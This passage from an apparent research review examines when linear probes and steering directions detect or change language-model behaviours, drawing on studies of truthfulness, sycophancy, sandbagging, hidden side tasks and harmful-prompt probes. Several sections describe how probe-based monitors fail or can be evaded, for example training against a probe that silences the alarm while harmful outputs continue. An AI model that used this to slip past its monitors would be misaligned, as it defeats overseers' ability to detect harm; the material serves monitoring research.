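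Which direction steers better depends on how later layers use the coordinates. If they read only the first one, a step of length 1 changes what they read by 1 along the mean difference and by about 0.71 along the probe's direction. If they subtract the noise as the probe does, the changes are 1 and about 1.41, so the probe's direction steers better.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these extremes. Each one is proportional to

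(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far to disregard that variation. In the example, if the noise has a variance of 1, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). It is close to the best probe when λ is small and to the mean difference when λ is large.

The experiments tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each edit so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that steered best lay closer to the mean difference than the directions that detected best did.

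The best probe was never the best direction for steering, but it sometimes worked as well as the mean difference, the standard choice. Its steering effect was 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's for truthfulness and 99 to 111 percent for sentiment. For sentiment, a direction between the two beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 percent, but most of that gain disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

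The effect of a direction also depended on the question. In a further test, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know". The share of wrong answers that changed to "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, and by 2 to 5 points among those it repeated consistently. A random direction with a matched side effect raised the share by 1 to 9 points among the rarely repeated answers, so part of the effect there came from how easily those answers changed.

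In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared mean differences with logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They measured detection on data unlike the training data. To measure steering, they edited the model's activations on a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present.

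| Behaviour | Best detector on new data (AUROC) | Best steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression (0.72) | Mean difference |
| High stakes | Logistic regression (0.77) | Mean difference |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference at the last token (0.88) | Logistic regression with learned token weights |

The pattern reversed for sycophancy, possibly because the sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final words. Averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference, while a probe that learned which tokens to weight could concentrate on it. Bajwa and Poesio steered only with the averaged version of the mean difference. The last-token version was the best detector of sycophancy, but they didn't steer with it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would also have steered best.

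Steering also affected the model's judgements much more than its own replies. In the high-stakes test on new conversations, the strongest edit along the mean difference shifted the model's judgement by more than the usual gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. When the model wrote replies under the same steering, another model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. A direction can therefore drive what a model reports about a text without driving what it writes. The ratings came from a single model, and the researchers did not check them against human judgements.

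### Intermediate results that the output doesn't read

In arithmetic, researchers can write down the steps a network might take and test whether it takes them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and "mod" means taking the remainder. For N = 45, B = 6 and D = 1, the division gives 7.5, rounding down gives 7, and the remainder after dividing by 6 is 1. The number 45 is indeed 113 in base 6.

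The networks were right 99.83 percent of the time on combinations of numbers and bases they hadn't seen. Linear probes at the position of D, the last input, recovered Bᴰ perfectly and explained 96 percent of the variance in the quotient N / Bᴰ. But probes also recovered these quantities from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well, so the probes' success doesn't by itself show that the trained networks were working through the formula.

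To find out what the output positions use from the position of D, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that attention carries between them with information from another problem, leaving everything else unchanged. If the output used the quotient from D's position, a replacement from a problem with a different N or B should change the answer.

| What differed in the other problem | Kept the original answer | Gave the other problem's answer |
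|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient was readable at the source of the route, but the route carried nothing that affected the answer except D. The change in D shows that the method can detect information the network uses, which makes the two null results much more convincing. A wider search found that N, B and D mostly reach the output positions separately. The network may still compute the quotient at those positions, and Darade and Thorat don't claim otherwise. They suggest that the copy of the quotient at the position of D may be a side effect of shared weights, as in circuit sharing.

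### Readable constraints in puzzle solvers

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one more slowly than the other. At the last step, probes detected Sudoku rule violations with about 88 percent accuracy and identified whether a maze path connected start and goal with more than 92 percent accuracy. Projecting out the probes' directions affected the solutions about as much as projecting out random directions.

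The states themselves did matter, since setting the slow state to zero throughout lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. In mazes, probes could read the path from both states about equally well, but the two states affected the output very differently. From the fourth step onwards, replacing the fast state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step.

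The direction tests don't rule out that the network uses information about rule violations. Each test removed a single direction, whereas amnesic probing often had to remove dozens or hundreds before a property was no longer readable. The network could have used information left in the other directions.

Rodrigues and Kang also found that ablating the 50 most active SAE features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, while ablating 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of the network trained with a different method, both losses were about 29.6 points. The ablations clearly disrupted the computation, but high activity did not identify the features that mattered most. The researchers ranked features by activity, not by how well they predicted anything, so this result bears only indirectly on predictive features.

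### "Reasoning" features that respond to words

Sometimes a feature predicts a behaviour without driving it because the feature tracks something else that usually accompanies the behaviour. Researchers often look for SAE features of reasoning by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text, but these texts also differ in vocabulary. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning.

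In each combination, 45 to 90 percent of the features became significantly more active, though some of the increases were small. When only large increases were counted, the share was 23 to 66 percent in the 14 main combinations.

The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features by having a language model write counterexamples. One was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in the style of someone thinking aloud. The model also reworded real reasoning to make the feature inactive without changing the content. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since a handful of counterexamples could rule out a feature that tracked reasoning in most ordinary text.

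Ma and colleagues suggest why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose the word "wait" adds 1 to a single coordinate, while the content of the reasoning adds 0.1 to each of 100 coordinates, which gives a vector of the same length. If the SAE's penalty on activity removes everything below 0.2, only the cue remains.

These tests mostly concern what activates a feature rather than what it does. The researchers steered with only three features, in one model. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 or 33.3 percent, depending on the feature. They describe these effects as minimal or harmful, but a fall to 13.6 percent is not evidence that the feature is inert. The drop could reflect a role in reasoning or general damage from a strong edit. Comparing it with the effect of steering along random directions at the same strength would help to separate the two.

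### Near-perfect probes at the start of training

Xun tested steering on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training each, and found null results in 43 of the 48 combinations. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, steering along the probe's direction pushed the answers the wrong way. If steering never had a real effect, about two combinations would still be expected to cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of a real effect.

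The probes were already near their ceiling at step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models' logit margins had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.65 at the four sizes for which Xun lists them. A network less than 1 percent of the way through training has had little time to learn the tasks, so the probes may have been detecting cues in the prompts themselves.

Xun describes the tasks as controlled contrasts in answer format. If one type of prompt contained a word or layout that the other lacked, that difference would enter the residual stream with the tokens, and a probe could detect it even in a network with random weights, as in the arithmetic study. Steering along the probe's direction would then alter a trace of the prompt's wording, and there would be little reason to expect the answer to change. Researchers could test this by training the same probes on untrained copies of Pythia and by training a simple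 classifier on the prompts' words alone. If either came close to an AUROC of 0.99, the probes' early success would not be evidence of what the models had learned.

A giveaway in the prompts wouldn't explain everything. The largest model eventually learned to express the answer, so some internal state must have been driving its answers by then. The probe's direction was apparently not that state, or was only a small part of it.

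The edits may also have been too weak to reveal an effect. Each one acted at a single layer, and a step of length 1 never changed the answer score by more than 0.016. Xun could not have detected effects of that size in the two largest models, where the measurement noise was about 0.03. However, Xun tried several strengths and found no trend, which makes a weak edit a less likely explanation. The mechanism could still be spread over several layers or directions.

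### Four kinds of failure

A predictive feature may fail an intervention test because of the network, the chosen direction, the label or the test.

| Kind of failure | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused information | The quotient at the position of D | Swap the information along the suspected route, and confirm that the same method works for something the network does use |
| Wrong direction | The SAE features most aligned with the truth probe | Test other features and directions that track the same label |
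| Confounded label | SAE "reasoning" features that respond to "wait" | Vary the cue and the behaviour separately |
| Weak intervention | Removing one direction from the puzzle solver | See whether new probes still recover the property, then remove more of it or edit more layers |

A feature that predicts a behaviour may fail to change it in an experiment for four reasons, and only the first makes the information itself a by-product. First, the network may not use the information, though this conclusion applies only to the pathway tested. Second, the experiment may have targeted the wrong direction, in which case the network may rely on the same information in another form. Third, the feature's label may be confounded, in which case the feature may have a real effect on something other than the behaviour in its name. Fourth, the intervention may have been too weak, which leaves the question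 open.

Several of these problems could explain Xun's null results: the prompts may contain a giveaway, the models may not use the direction, or the edits may have been too small to have a measurable effect. Changing the prompts would test the first explanation. Patching whole activations between prompts with different answers would show whether the chosen layer matters at all, and repeating the edits at several layers would test whether the original edits were too limited.

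## When is a by-product still useful?

A feature that does not cause a behaviour can still help detect it. Researchers use features to detect or predict a behaviour, to change it, and to explain it. Each use has different requirements for how the feature is causally related to the behaviour.

A detector needs only a feature that reliably correlates with the behaviour, whether that feature is a cause, a readout or a side effect of a shared cause. To change the behaviour, a researcher needs a feature whose edits affect the output, and this can be a state that comes after the decision. To explain the model's choice, the feature must have helped produce the decision in the unedited run. The table applies these requirements to the toy network, where y is the behaviour, n₂ is the sum and r is the unit that copies the decision d.

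| Unit | Detects y? | Changes y when edited? | Explains the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r, if y copies r | Yes | Yes | No, only how the choice reaches the output |
| r, if y copies d | Yes | No | No |

### Why an inert feature can be the better detector

A rash can identify measles even though treating the rash doesn't cure the infection. Similarly, a consequence of a decision can be a better detector than any one of its causes, because it reflects their combined result. In the toy network, the first digit i is a cause of y, but its AUROC over all 1,000 inputs is about 0.78, counting ties as half, compared with 1.0 for the inert side unit r.

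In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built detectors that flag an action using activations that can't have caused it. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. To monitor an AI agent, they added a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", both of which they supplied. The activations come from this added exchange, after the agent has chosen its action.

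In SHADE-Arena, where some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden side task, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The margin is small, but probes are also far cheaper to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as language models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They judged the probes by error rates. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

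### Predicting how a model will generalise

By-products may also help predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets using examples that fitted more than one rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, extended the work to 270 models.

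A model could learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only those whose brackets are properly nested. Proper nesting also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| (() | No | No | Training |
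|)( | Yes | No | Testing the rule |

The counting rule and the nesting rule give the same answers on the training strings, and every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of that kind. On the test strings, a model that uses the counting rule answers True, and one that uses the nesting rule answers False.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. They examined the heads only on strings like those in training. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings, both among two-layer models and among three-layer models.

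The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This made models with heads that consistently attended to the violations worse at applying the nesting rule. But it improved models with heads that switched between violations and other positions depending on how the string ended. The presence of this second type of head therefore predicted that a model would apply the nesting rule, even though the heads' attention patterns made the model worse at applying it.

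Those heads weren't by-products, because removing their attention patterns changed the behaviour. Li and colleagues found a closer example of a by-product in 79 models that turned statements into questions, some by moving the first auxiliary verb and others by moving the main clause's auxiliary. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted that a model would move that auxiliary, but ablating them had almost no effect on the models' behaviour on new sentences. Other components may have compensated, so the heads could still have had a role.

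These correlations hold across many models trained on the same task. Something in training, such as the random starting weights, may have led to both the heads and the rule. To find the correlations, the researchers needed a large set of models whose behaviour on the test inputs they could check, and a developer with one large model doesn't have such a set.

Kaufmann and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that only intervention can explain behaviour, but it shows that observation can predict behaviour, which is a weaker claim. The heads that worked against the nesting rule can't explain how the models applied it. Li and colleagues describe their aim as prediction and compare it to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that the purpose of theories is to predict observations.

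### Late signals

A readout becomes active only after the decision, but it can still come early enough to act on. If a program checks the activations before it releases a reply, even a last-layer readout can block the reply. But if an agent's tool calls run immediately, an alarm triggered by one call can only stop the next.

In one example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, the probe's score crossed the alarm threshold at the first step of the hidden task. An alarm at that point could limit the damage but would not give advance warning. A developer who wants advance warning needs a feature that predicts the decision before the model makes it, and such a feature may be less accurate because later information can still change the outcome.

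### New inputs

If a behaviour does not depend on a feature, the feature can stop predicting the behaviour on unusual inputs without causing any error that training would correct. A probe can also learn a cue that accompanies the behaviour only in the probe's training data.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5 percent accurate on held-out prompts from its training datasets. On two new collections of harmful prompts, it detected only 29.0 and 41.7 percent.

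To see what such probes were detecting, the researchers replaced the harmful content in prompts but kept the wording around it, for example changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. A Llama probe still classified 79 percent of the harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased these versions, the figure fell to 4 percent, so the probe was relying heavily on phrasing. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases also did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

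*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC even further, from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning the probes usually ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The probes' AUROC was 0.89 when the text could reveal the behaviour, and 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it.

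Hollinsworth and colleagues got a much better result in a similar test. They used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the lie from the truth with an AUROC of 0.995. Their probes were more complex than linear ones and combined activations from several layers and tokens. The training data was also much more varied, with 28 families of examples. Probes can therefore work on new inputs, though these results don't guarantee that they will pass other tests.

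Even a change in prompt length can make a probe fail. Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 8 and every other token −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. Ten harmful tokens in a 50-token prompt give an average of 0.8. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is −0.91, so the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and improved the results by using the highest token scores instead of averages. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defences.

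Another approach restricts a probe to a small set of directions in the model's activations. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived such directions by prompting models to adopt contrasting personas. Across ten datasets, the restricted probes generalised better than probes trained on the full activations.

### Further training

A probe can keep working after the model changes substantially. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model developed from each. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used for training.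 A vector rotated by 30 degrees keeps 87 percent of its length along its old direction.

New data reduced the probes' performance more than the new models did. Tsatsos chose an alarm threshold that caught 90 percent of harmful prompts in the original dataset. On a second dataset, the same threshold caught only 19 to 34 percent, depending on the base model. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The study measured how well the probes classified prompts, so it doesn't show whether the probes would predict what the models do.

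The models in that study had no training incentive to avoid the probe. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) tested models that did. Training against a fixed probe moved the models' activations to the harmless side of its boundary, but their outputs remained largely harmful. The activations still contained the information a linear probe would need to detect the harm.

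A uniform shift in scores can disable an alarm without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmful outputs score 3, harmless ones score −1 and the alarm threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 4, the new scores are −1 and −5. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the alarm never sounds. Lowering the threshold to −3 would fix this, but someone would have to notice the shift first.

### Silencing the alarm or the behaviour

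The most serious risk of monitoring a by-product is that training can remove the by-product and leave the behaviour unchanged. In the toy network, suppose an alarm sounds whenever the side unit r is 1. For all 717 inputs whose sum is above 10, setting r to 0 would silence the alarm and leave y at 1. Training that penalised the alarm could have the same effect by removing the connection from d to r.

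If the alarm read d instead, setting d to 0 would also turn off the behaviour. Training could still produce a new route from n₂ to y that bypasses d, so monitoring a cause makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

A single-author forum post from 2026 separates three tests of a direction: whether it detects a behaviour, whether steering along it changes the behaviour, and whether projecting it out "silences" the behaviour. The author tested directions found by mean differences and logistic regression for refusal and sycophancy. According to the post, every direction passed the first two tests, with detection AUROCs of at least 0.91 on held-out data, but its table lists an AUROC of 0.49 for one direction. Results on the third test were mixed.

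| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed to reduce it | Failed at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

The author's explanation is that a mean difference can include a confound, such as formality or sentence length. In Gemma-2, the author removed the direction of greatest variation within each group and recomputed the mean difference. Projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points. The author also proposes using the cosine between the original and recomputed directions to choose which one to project out. A working direction existed in 17 of 22 cases, and this rule found one in all 17, but the author set its cut-off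 using the same data.

Removing a direction can fail to stop a behaviour because later layers compensate, or can stop it by damaging something else, so the post goes too far in treating silencing as the only proof that a direction gives control over a behaviour. But the results show why a developer shouldn't remove a direction and then use the same direction to check whether the removal worked. After removal its value is always zero, so a probe that reads only that direction will report no sign of the behaviour even if the behaviour continues.

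### Does a monitor need a causal account?

Some researchers hold that a monitor only needs to predict accurately. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, describes a related change in which its interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and began measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. By that standard, a probe succeeds if it catches enough harmful requests with few false alarms, whether or not the feature it reads affects the model's behavior.

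Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader claim only if we can rule out other internal mechanisms that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a probe for harm and a probe for alarming words can be equally accurate on one dataset and differ widely in accuracy on the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that with a causal account, developers know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is wrong.

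The best evidence for this side comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct, including on altered prompts. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two limits. They tested states that earlier work had identified as causes of the answer, using an ordinary probe and counterfactual simulation. Counterfactual simulation was an interchange intervention that copied the state from the new problem into runs on problems the model had already solved.

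| Method | AUROC on familiar prompts | AUROC with a new currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal states | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, the two probes were equally accurate and the simulation was worse. With the new format, the simulation was clearly best, and it came first in 8 of 10 such tests across five tasks. Causal states gave a smaller advantage when both methods were probes, with probes on those states beating probes at the last prompt token by 0.02 to 0.22 in six tests and about equal in the other four. In the price task, most of the gain therefore came from running an intervention for each new problem, which takes extra computation.

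Some states in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Causal findings can also fail to hold for new inputs. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns from their bracket classifiers, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but the effects on the test strings were substantial. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A developer who tested the removal only on familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.
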